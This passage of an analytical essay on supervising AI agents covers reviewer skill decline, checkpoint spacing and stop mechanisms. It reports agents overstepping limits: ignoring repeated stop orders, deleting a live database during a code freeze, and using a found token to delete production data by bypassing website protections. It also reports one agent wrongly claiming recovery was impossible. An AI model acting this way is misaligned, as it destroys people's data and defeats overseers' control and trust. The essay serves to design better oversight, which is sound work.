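The first three steps have some direct support. In the research on developers, for example, people treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The last two depend on analogy. The essay study recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote with a chatbot, which is not the same as a lasting loss of ability. Some of the testimony is also weak, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment.

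Dissanayake and colleagues add evidence about agents, but not about lasting decline. One person they interviewed described becoming careless once the agent was "doing a good job", and another described coding skills "getting rusty". In their experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent and were often confident even as they missed its silent errors. A single experiment like this can show that people miss errors, but not that months of supervising made them worse at finding them. To test that, researchers would have to measure how well the same people judge or do the work before and after a long period of supervising agents, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that does this.

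Even if people do get worse, the cause may be lack of practice rather than oversight. The evidence on skill fits this simpler explanation, since the Polish doctors weren't supervising an agent and the essay writers had handed over part of their own work. Someone who delegates everything to an agent and never checks it would lose at least as much practice as someone who supervises it. If lack of practice is the cause, a check that makes the person work something out should slow the decline, while one that takes a single click should make little difference.

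Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions across a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. These differences make adaptation harder, but not impossible. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent often, which is at least a sign that some people do adapt.

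### Whether a reliable agent still needs checks

A highly reliable agent generally needs few checks for routine errors, so it matters little if people get worse at checking for them. Suppose an agent has completed 500 runs without a failure. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, at roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, or 0.6% per run. If a failure costs $50 to fix, the expected loss is at most about $0.30 per run, so a $1 check isn't worthwhile.

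The same record is far less reassuring if a failure could cost $200,000, because the expected loss could then be as high as $1,200 per run. Bringing that limit down to $1 would take 600,000 clean runs, and the agent, its tasks and the systems around it would probably change long before then. The true failure rate may be so low that checking is a waste of money, but nobody can learn that from ordinary experience. A long run of successes therefore justifies fewer checks on routine work, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

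Checks for severe errors can still be rare if they cover the few actions that could cause them. Anthropic used Claude to classify about a million actions by agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a person who is rarely asked to approve an action will have had little recent practice, and people tend to miss rare problems anyway. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

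### Checks kept for practice

One way to invest in that training is to involve people more often than the risk requires. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work.

An experiment they cite gives some reason to expect this to work. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. At first, participants detected few of the system's failures. Some then took over the engine task for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than before. The benefit lasted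 for the rest of the session, but one session is too short to show whether occasional practice preserves skill over months.

The participants improved after doing the task themselves, rather than after approving the automation's actions. Extra approval requests for safe actions would provide much less practice and add to the false alarms that teach people to click "yes". A programmer who supervises a coding agent would probably gain more from fixing a bug by hand each week, or from reviewing a few past runs with known errors and then seeing the answers. At $100 an hour, one hour a week costs about $5,000 a year. That is hard to justify if the agent's worst mistake costs $50, but cheap if the supervisor is the last person who can stop a $200,000 mistake.

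## Too late: checks that arrive after the damage

Practice helps a supervisor recognise a mistake, but recognising it is useful only while there is still time to prevent the loss. A check is too late when the time needed to stop the action is longer than the time available. Both times start when the agent begins the action. The time available ends when undoing the effect is no longer practical. The time needed ends when a person has noticed what is happening, understood it and decided to stop it, and the stop has taken effect.

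A check can come too late when the agent acts first and relies on someone to step in, or when it asks only after the harm has begun. Requesting approval before the action avoids this problem.

### Twelve seconds in the branch cleanup

Suppose the agent deletes the forty remote branches one at a time, at two per second. The user is watching and has a stop button that works.

| Stage | Seconds | Total so far | Branches already gone |
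|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that something is being deleted | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Understands that these are the remote copies | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Decides and presses the button | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| The agent stops | 1 | 12 | 24 |

The stop comes too late for 24 of the 40 branches. If the six branches with unmerged work are spread evenly through the list, the user saves two or three of them. Understanding the names in 3 seconds instead of 6 would save about one more.

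If a single command deleted all forty, the same reaction would save nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that shell commands and calls to other software combine many small steps into one, so each mistake has larger consequences. These commands and calls also leave the person less to interrupt.

The user in this example responds too late. A user who is at lunch when the deletion starts finds out too late, and reacting quickly afterwards won't help. A user can also react in time but tell the agent to stop without effect, perhaps because the agent carries on or has already handed the job to the server. Finally, the agent may ask only after taking the step that needed approval. If it deletes the branches and then asks whether to "finish the cleanup", neither answer will bring back the colleague's work.

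### Stop messages that stopped nothing

When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails, a stop did not take effect. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue's instruction to ask first had worked for weeks in a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger. When the record of a session grows too long for a model to handle, the software condenses it, and Yue says the instruction was lost in the process. Zhong and colleagues list instructions lost in this way among the causes of 28 of their 290 reports.

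The screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what was going on. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which Yue says that nothing worked until she had killed all the processes on the computer.

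Yue took about a minute to go from the first question to the first order, and at least two more minutes passed before a stop worked. Reading faster would have saved a minute at most, while a working stop button on the phone would have saved the rest. The screenshot doesn't show how many emails disappeared each minute, so it is hard to tell how many the button would have saved.

The original instruction and the later messages had the same weakness because both relied on the model to read and follow them. Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on how the model responded to a message.

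### Databases deleted before anyone knew

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, as Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. Lemkin had also told it to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Lemkin came back to the project after ordering the freeze and found the data gone.

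Lemkin learned of the deletion late, but Replit was still able to recover the data. The agent had told him that this was impossible. Lemkin seems to have believed it, although The Stack found that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Dhaka Stream quotes Replit's chief executive calling it a one-click restore. The agent's wrong answer could have caused further harm, because someone who thinks the data is gone for good may start rebuilding over it or let the last backup expire. After a loss like this, the company that stores the data is a better source on recovery than the agent.

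A later case has more exact timings. PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental firms, kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account of what a coding agent did to the database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes how the incident ended.

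| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April 2026, afternoon | The agent hits a login problem in a test environment, finds an access token in an unrelated file, and uses it to delete a storage volume |
| 9 seconds later | The live database and the backups on the same volume are gone |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday morning | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of them |
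| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether recovery is possible |
| Later | Railway recovers the database |

Learning earlier would hardly have helped Crane. Someone watching this agent would have had 9 seconds to notice, understand and stop the command, and participants in Yan's experiment took about 8 seconds just to answer a plain-language request. Even a stop within those 9 seconds might have failed, because the agent had already sent its one request to Railway's server.

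Volumes deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent directly from software took effect immediately. Railway's staff already knew this. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case, and an employee replied that the 48 hours applied only to the website. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48 hours to direct requests, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

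Recovering the rental firms' data did not undo all the damage. By then, the loss had disrupted the firms' Saturday morning, and Crane had gone back to a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Zhong and colleagues' collection gives a rougher estimate of how often harm can be undone. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to reverse. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, and 10% noticed later. In the remaining cases, which came from security researchers, the affected user never noticed. These figures probably understate late discovery, since people don't report losses they haven't found.

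The worst failures may also be the hardest to spot. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated descriptions of ways an agent can fail, and they expected the more severe failures to be harder to notice. The study did not test how long people took to notice a real failure.

### How quickly people take over from a machine

Driving researchers have measured how long people need to respond when automation fails. Some automated cars drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. The time left before a collision or other limit is called the time budget, which corresponds to the time available here. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. Each time ran from the request, or from the hazard if there was no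 request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Drivers took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over if they had been holding a phone or other device, but only 0.29 seconds longer if they had been doing a visual task that left their hands free. They were a full second faster the second time they took over, but 1.35 seconds slower when they had more time to respond, so a slow response can mean that the driver saw no need to hurry. One of the longest averages, 19.8 seconds, came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

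Many drivers would need more than 2.72 seconds to take over from an automated car. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. Earlier reviews suggested that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seems adequate. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) warns that times in real cars can differ substantially.

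People who supervise agents probably need longer to respond than drivers do. A driver who looks up and sees a stationary car immediately understands the situation and knows what to do. The user in the branch cleanup has to read a list of names and work out which copies they refer to. If a distracted driver needs 7 to 10 seconds, a distracted user may well need half a minute or more, even when already at the screen.

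### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and she died. Uber's system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what happened:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
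| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar first detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system keeps changing its classification and finds no need to brake |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and, by design, holds back for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
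| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

The alarm sounded after the system was effectively committed, only 0.2 seconds before impact. That is less than a third of even the fastest average take-over time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. Without the one-second pause, the alarm could have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, still less than half the mean take-over time.

Uber had added the pause out of concern that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. In general, a detector that requires more evidence before giving a warning raises fewer false alarms, but its correct warnings come later.

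Most of the delay came before the operator looked up. The operator turned the wheel about one second later, which is quick by the standards of the driving studies. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. The operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, the kind of lapse that long, uneventful supervision encourages.

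An automatic stop could have acted in the time that remained. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted an emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. In 17 variations, its system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

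Yue, Crane and the Tempe operator all acted fairly soon after noticing the problem, and none of these four incidents is a clear example of someone who learned in time but reacted too slowly. In these incidents, training people to react faster would have achieved less than telling them earlier or giving them a working way to stop the system. Four cases are too few to show how common each kind of lateness is.

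### Designs that buy time

When an agent only drafts an action and a person carries it out, the person can take as much time as they want to check it. A consultant whom Goldman interviewed had a client who wanted to automate all messages to investors. The agent wrote the emails, but a person decided whether to send them. This works well for a few important messages, but with hundreds of routine ones, the person again has too many requests to review.

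Delayed sending lets the action go ahead unless someone objects. The delay must be longer than the time needed, which for an absent person includes the wait until they next look. Suppose a user checks the agent's outgoing messages every 30 minutes and needs 5 minutes to read them and cancel any bad ones. If the agent writes messages at random times, the user can stop this share of the bad ones:

| Delay before sending | Share the user can stop in time |
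|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None |
| 10 minutes | One in six |
| 20 minutes | Half |
| 35 minutes | All |

The table assumes that the user recognises every bad message. A notification can shorten the wait if somebody reads it. When someone deletes a volume, Railway emails the account's administrators a link to restore it, according to a support thread titled *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. Without that email, a small firm could lose a volume on Friday afternoon and find on Monday that the 48 hours for restoring it had run out.

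A drawback of long delays is that the situation can change between the decision and the action. At five o'clock, a user might approve deleting forty branches at seven, and at six a colleague might add work to one of them. The software should check the branches again just before deleting them, and keep any that have changed.

Staging holds a whole set of changes in a separate place until the person accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that does this for coding agents. The agent works as if its changes were real, but the original files don't change until the user commits them. The system also saves the state after individual commands, so the agent can inspect what a command did and go back. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user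 could still reject them because they were staged. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and needed fewer interactions with the user.

When an agent stages its changes, a review at the end comes in time because nothing permanent has happened to the files yet. But a user who faces several hundred staged changes may still miss the bad one and accept them all.

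Backups give people more time to undo damage only if the agent can't destroy them too. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its database, and one command deleted both. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. Backups need to be recent too, since restoring a three-month-old copy loses the last three months of work.

Isolated environments let an agent make mistakes on a copy. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in one, but the token it found also gave access to the live system. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to choose. A test environment is isolated only if the credentials the agent can reach don't work anywhere else.

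Designers can also enforce a stop outside the model, so that the stop works whatever the model does. One of Railway's commands for deleting files does not run when an AI agent calls it. Prisma, which makes database tools, blocks the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. Such rules help only if the tool detects the agent and the agent can't get the same result another way. In the PocketOS case, the agent bypassed the protections on Railway's website by sending its request directly to the server. A rule on the server would have applied to both routes.

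Stopping a running agent requires a control that ends its process or cancels its credentials. With either one, Yue would not have had to run to the computer. But these controls can't recall a request that another system has already accepted, so a stop button works best when the receiving system waits before carrying out requests.

### Where undo fails

Backups cannot undo some effects. As Zhong and colleagues put it, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". The owner can limit the damage by replacing a leaked password before anyone uses it, but nobody can replace a medical record or a private message. YoloFS therefore controls access to sensitive files before the agent reads them, because holding back the agent's changes does not prevent a disclosure.

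A payment can be reversed only if someone else cooperates. The sender can ask for the money back, but the bank may refuse and the recipient may have spent it. Similarly, a second email can correct the first, but the recipient may already have read the first and acted on it.

Undoing a change also becomes harder as other people build on it. After Crane restored the old backup, some newer customers were missing from the PocketOS database but still in the payment system, which continued to bill them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

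Even when everything is in one place, a rollback can destroy good work along with the bad. Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits, so the amount lost grows with the work done since the last good state. A mistake found after three days may still be reversible, but rolling back could discard three days of work, and repairing the damage by hand may take less effort.

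## How far apart to space checkpoints in a task

Frequent checks limit how much work a rollback discards, but each check takes time. If the agent can repair every error by redoing work, finding the best spacing takes only arithmetic.

### The square-root rule

Operators of large computers faced this trade-off decades ago. A program that ran for hours could crash, so they had it save its state at intervals and restarted it from the last save. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out how often to save. If a save takes C minutes and crashes come M minutes apart on average, the best interval T is about

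T = √(2 × C × M)

If saving a checkpoint takes C minutes and happens every T minutes, saving takes up a share C/T of the running time. A crash comes halfway through an interval on average and destroys T/2 minutes of work, so one crash every M minutes wastes a share T/(2M). As Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, the total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives T = √(2CM).

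For an agent, a person's check replaces the save and an error replaces the crash. If a check takes one minute and the agent makes an error every 50 minutes, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 50) = 10 minutes:

| Minutes between checks | Time spent checking | Time spent redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 25% |
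| 40 | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total only from 20% to 25%, so rough estimates of C and M are good enough. That may help explain why the rule has lasted. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used it for fifty years. Young's example was an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save a checkpoint and failed about every 14.7 hours of running time, which gave an interval of 21 minutes.

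Young assumed that failures occur at random and at a constant rate, that the operator notices them at once, and that saving takes little time compared with the time between failures. Young admitted that real failures often come in groups, because people may think they have removed the cause when they haven't. Agents' mistakes probably come in groups too, since a user who misdiagnoses a mistake will soon see it again.

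Applying the rule to people also assumes that a minute of the person's time is worth as much as a minute of the agent's. If a lost agent minute is worth only a fifth as much, the best interval rises from 10 minutes to 22. It also rises if the person is busy elsewhere. When a check takes 15 minutes, including the time to get back to other work, the rule gives about 39 minutes, although the formula becomes less accurate when C is that large.

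### Errors that stay hidden until someone looks

A crash is obvious immediately, but an agent that misreads "old branches" keeps working normally. Aupy and colleagues studied a similar problem in supercomputers, where corrupted data can go unnoticed until a test reveals it. How this delay in detection changes the best interval between checkpoints depends on what the test reveals.

If a check shows only that something in the last stretch of work is wrong, the agent has to redo the whole stretch. It then loses T minutes of work per error instead of T/2, so the 2 drops out of the formula and the best interval in the example falls to √(1 × 50), or about 7 minutes. If the person can find the first wrong step and let the agent resume from there, the average loss is again half an interval, plus the time it takes to find that step.

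Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested the case in which an error loses all the work since the last check. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with about a 4.9% chance of error at each step, and used a program to check the results. They then counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps. Of the intervals they tried, those with the lowest total were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. The best interval doubled each time the value assigned to a check quadrupled, which fits a square-root relationship. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how it applies to human reviewers, because the program never misjudged a result.

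The same paper proves that if the time a check takes grows in proportion to the amount of work checked, the best policy is to check after every step. Waiting saves no time, because the person reads the same amount in total. Real checks take some time that grows with the work and some that is fixed, such as the time to switch to the agent's window and remember the task. Only the fixed time belongs in the formula. If reading takes 40 of the 60 seconds in the example, C is 20 seconds and the best interval is just under 6 minutes.

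Redoing lost work may also take less time than the rule assumes. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) ran a coding agent on 12 tasks, made each run fail at a chosen point, and compared recovery with and without a particular saved state. As in Young's paper, the checkpoints were only saves, and no person reviewed the work. The first save reduced recovery time by 100 seconds on average. A second save one step later protected about 42 seconds of work but didn't make recovery any faster. An agent that starts again doesn't repeat its earlier actions one by one, and may reach the same point by a shorter route. The runs had only three or four steps, and about three quarters of the work was in the first, so the second save had little chance to help. Still, the result suggests measuring how long agents take to recover instead of assuming that an hour of lost work takes an hour to replace.

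### A model of how people check agents

Young's rule leaves out how a person finds and fixes an error. Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise existing agents, including Manus and ChatGPT Agent. Each person did five tasks, such as filling an online cart with pizza ingredients or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In most tasks they checked only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. Some agents let users take over at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look.

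Participants mostly handled errors in the same way, which Zhou and colleagues call the confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo cycle:

1. The user looks at the current state and decides whether it is right.
2. If it is wrong, the user goes back to the last state known to be right and inspects each later step until the first error appears.
3. The user tells the agent what went wrong.
4. The agent redoes that step and every step after it.

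The model looks for the checkpoints that make the expected total time as short as possible. Each step k has a probability p of succeeding, written pₖ, and once one step fails, everything after it counts as wrong. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)]

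The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(i) is the lowest expected time from step i, the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks. V is zero once the user has confirmed the last step. P(no error) is the product of the success probabilities for steps i + 1 to j. P(first error at m) is the product of the success probabilities for steps i + 1 to m − 1, times 1 − pₘ.

The terms in the square brackets are in the order of the cycle. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects m − i steps to find it and then explains the correction. The agent redoes the j − m + 1 steps from m to j, and the user knows only that the work is right up to step m − 1. Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time when they compute the schedule, because someone has to correct every error wherever the checks are.

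### The example, worked backwards

Because V(i) depends on the values for later steps, the calculation starts at the end of the task. In the paper's example, five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time.

After step 4, the only possible check is after step 5. It costs 1. With probability 0.15 step 5 is wrong, which costs 1 to diagnose and 1 to redo, and the user is then back where they started:

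V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

This gives V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.53.

After step 3, the user can wait until the end or stop at step 4. If they wait, the first error is at step 4 with probability 0.15, and at step 5 with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275:

T(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + V(4))

If waiting is the better choice, V(3) equals T(3, 5), and solving the equation gives about 2.39. Stopping at step 4 costs

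T(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) = 2.96

The extra check adds more than half a unit of time, so it isn't worth making. Continuing back to the start gives the whole schedule:

| Verified up to | Best next check | Expected time | Next-best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 | None |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 | After step 4 (2.96) |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 | After step 4 (3.52) |
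| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 | After step 2 (5.50) |
| Start | After step 2 | 7.51 | After step 1 (7.69) |

The paper's description of the example seems inconsistent with this table. It puts the next check after step 3 for a user who starts at state 2, but under the printed equation it is better to wait until step 5 (3.22 against 3.67). The two match if the paper's starting numbers refer to the next step the agent will run rather than the last step the user has verified.

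If nothing goes wrong, the user checks twice, after step 2 and after step 5. The expected time is 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking after every step and 9.68 for a single review at the end. These figures exclude correction time and the agent's first attempt at the five steps, which are the same for every schedule. The early check saves time because the first two steps are the least reliable, and an error there would spoil the three steps that follow.

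### Where the steps differ

Evenly spaced checks make sense when all steps are alike. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different problem, tracing a bad final result to the stage that caused it. The trace of an error fades as later stages build on it, so the hardest stage to judge is the one furthest before the next inspection. If the trace fades equally fast at every stage, even spacing makes that hardest stage as easy to judge as possible. If some stages hide errors more than others, inspections should be closer together there. For example, condensing fifty files into one paragraph hides errors more than adding a line to a file does.

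In one simulation by Zhou and colleagues, four steps in the middle of a 16-step task were less reliable than the rest, and the model placed more checks among them. In another, each check took longer than the one before, and the model spaced the checks further apart towards the end.

Exact placement matters less when the steps are equally reliable. Zhou and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs each of their model's schedule and of random schedules, in which every step had the same chance of becoming a checkpoint. Too few random checks led to long repairs, and too many wasted time on confirmation. The best random schedule had about as many checks as the model's and was only slightly slower.

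Error rates may also change as a run goes on. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks, while a constant error rate would have predicted 33.0%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the error rate rises during a run. But across the ten models in *Beyond pass@1*, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than the fall to 34% predicted by applying a constant error rate to that average. Such comparisons can't establish whether error rates change during a run, because they also reflect differences between tasks, as Zhao showed for similar data.

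The disagreement affects spacing less than it seems to. If the error rate doubles halfway through a run, the best interval shrinks only from 10 minutes to 7, and a user who keeps checking every 10 minutes loses little time. The case for an early check depends more on how much later work an early mistake can spoil.

### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with end review in an experiment with 48 people. The participants supervised a simulated agent, which let the researchers control its speed and its errors:

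| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Each user did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a review at the end, and the error was in the same place both times. Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Users spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Diagnosis took 17% less time, and redoing work took 22% less.

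Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. When review happens only at the end, an early error means the agent has to redo almost the whole task. A late error leaves little to redo, so the earlier checks take time without preventing anything.

The overall saving therefore depends on how often errors occur and where. Each participant also did one task without an error, but the 13.54% apparently comes only from the paired tasks, which all contained errors. At the success rates in the table, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. If the extra checks add 20 seconds to an error-free run and a third of runs are error-free, the average saving drops from 36 seconds to about 17. If nine in ten runs are error-free,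 the same schedule takes an average of 14 seconds longer per run than end review.

Most of the time saved was time the user would have spent waiting for the agent. On average, the agent's work made up 78% of the total time, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. Diagnosis was only about four seconds shorter per task, and the extra confirmation may have taken longer than that. Someone who can do other work while the agent runs might prefer a slower run with fewer interruptions. But waiting time is often hard to use. Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) could not predict how long an agent would take, and one said that it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Some of the waiting, but not all of it, should therefore count as lost time.

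### Why participants liked the checks

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, 7 preferred review at the end and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. Some said finding an error at the end was confusing because they didn't know which step to look at first.

These tasks were short, in a session of about 15 minutes, and between checks the participants saw a screen saying that the agent was working, so the checks had little to interrupt. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which studied posts by people who use the agent OpenClaw in daily life, gives a less favourable picture of checks during a run. It found that users who described the agent's work as useful had set their conditions before a run or reviewed the result afterwards. Questions during a run annoyed them, especially about steps they had already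 approved or in places where they couldn't answer.

The two findings are compatible. In the experiment, each check covered new work and was shown to someone waiting for it. Some of the complaints about OpenClaw are about repeated questions, which better spacing alone wouldn't prevent. A schedule that works for someone watching the screen may also annoy someone who has stepped away.

The number of checks participants wanted also didn't always match the agent's reliability. They wanted more checks for important tasks such as planning a trip, and only one at the end for groceries. But agents often failed at shopping, so the model's schedule had frequent checks there. Participants may have been considering the stakes, which the model leaves out. In the model, a wrong flight booking and a wrong brand of cheese are equally bad if they take equally long to fix.

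### When the reviewer misses errors

The model assumes that a user who looks at a wrong state always recognises that it is wrong. Participants in the eight-person study missed errors in 5 of their 40 tasks, even though they knew the researchers were studying how they checked.

Young's rule can include a reviewer who misses some errors. Let d be the catch rate, and suppose that each later check offers the same chance of catching an error that earlier ones missed. An error then survives (1 − d)/d extra intervals on average, so the expected loss rises from T/2 to T × (1/d − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

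T = √(C × M / (1/d − 1/2))

With a one-minute check and an error every 50 minutes, this gives:

| Catch rate | Best interval | Total time spent checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 minutes | 20% |
| 50% | 5.8 minutes | 35% |
| 15% | 2.8 minutes | 70% |

The formula calls for more checks when the reviewer is worse, about 21 an hour at a catch rate of 15%, compared with 6 an hour for a perfect reviewer. This is reasonable if the reviewer misses errors by chance, but if fatigue is the cause, more checks could lower the catch rate further, and the formula would then call for even more. Young's rule and the model of Zhou and colleagues both omit fatigue and assume that the hundredth check is as good as the first.

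The assumption that each check offers a fresh chance to catch a mistake is also optimistic. A user who accepted the wrong reading of "old branches" at the first check will probably accept it again at the second, because nothing new has drawn attention to it. Extra checks then take time and attention without catching the mistake.

Quick automatic tests are often a better way to deal with a weak reviewer. If tests catch and fix four out of five errors immediately, the remaining errors come 250 minutes apart instead of 50, and the best interval for a perfect reviewer rises from 10 minutes to 22. Aupy and colleagues found a similar advantage in supercomputers, where several quick verifications between two slow saves could reduce the total waste. But the tests have to catch the kind of error that matters, and a test suite that finds broken code can't show whether the user wanted the remote branches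 deleted.

### What better agents change

The experiment's success rates came from agents available in 2025, which would have completed only about a third of the tasks without an error. As agents improve, checks for repairable errors should move further apart. Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate in a simulated 16-step image-editing task. At 70% per step or below, the model put a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the end review remained.

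Young's rule gives a similar result. In that simulation, a check takes 10 seconds, as does redoing a step. The rule gives an interval between checks of about 5 steps at a success rate of 91% and about 14 steps at 99%, which is nearly the whole task.

Because of the square root, the interval grows more slowly than reliability does. With one-minute checks:

| Average time between errors | Best interval | Share of checks that find a new error | Total time spent checking and redoing |
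|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | About 20% | 20% |
| 500 minutes | 32 minutes | About 6% | 6% |
| 5,000 minutes | 100 minutes | About 2% | 2% |

An agent that makes a hundredth as many errors needs a tenth as many checks. The chance that a check finds an error then falls from about one in five to one in fifty. People tend to miss errors that turn up so rarely, so the assumption of a perfect reviewer becomes less realistic as agents improve. This matters little for repairable errors, because checks and repairs take little total effort by then.

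Spacing rules give the wrong answer for an action that nobody can undo. Suppose the agent in the branch cleanup gets each of its ten steps right 99% of the time. The model's best schedule would be a single check after step 10, when the agent has already deleted the remote branches. The model would count a mistake found there as a few steps to redo, but redoing them would not bring back a colleague's unmerged work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future versions of the model include other costs and mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

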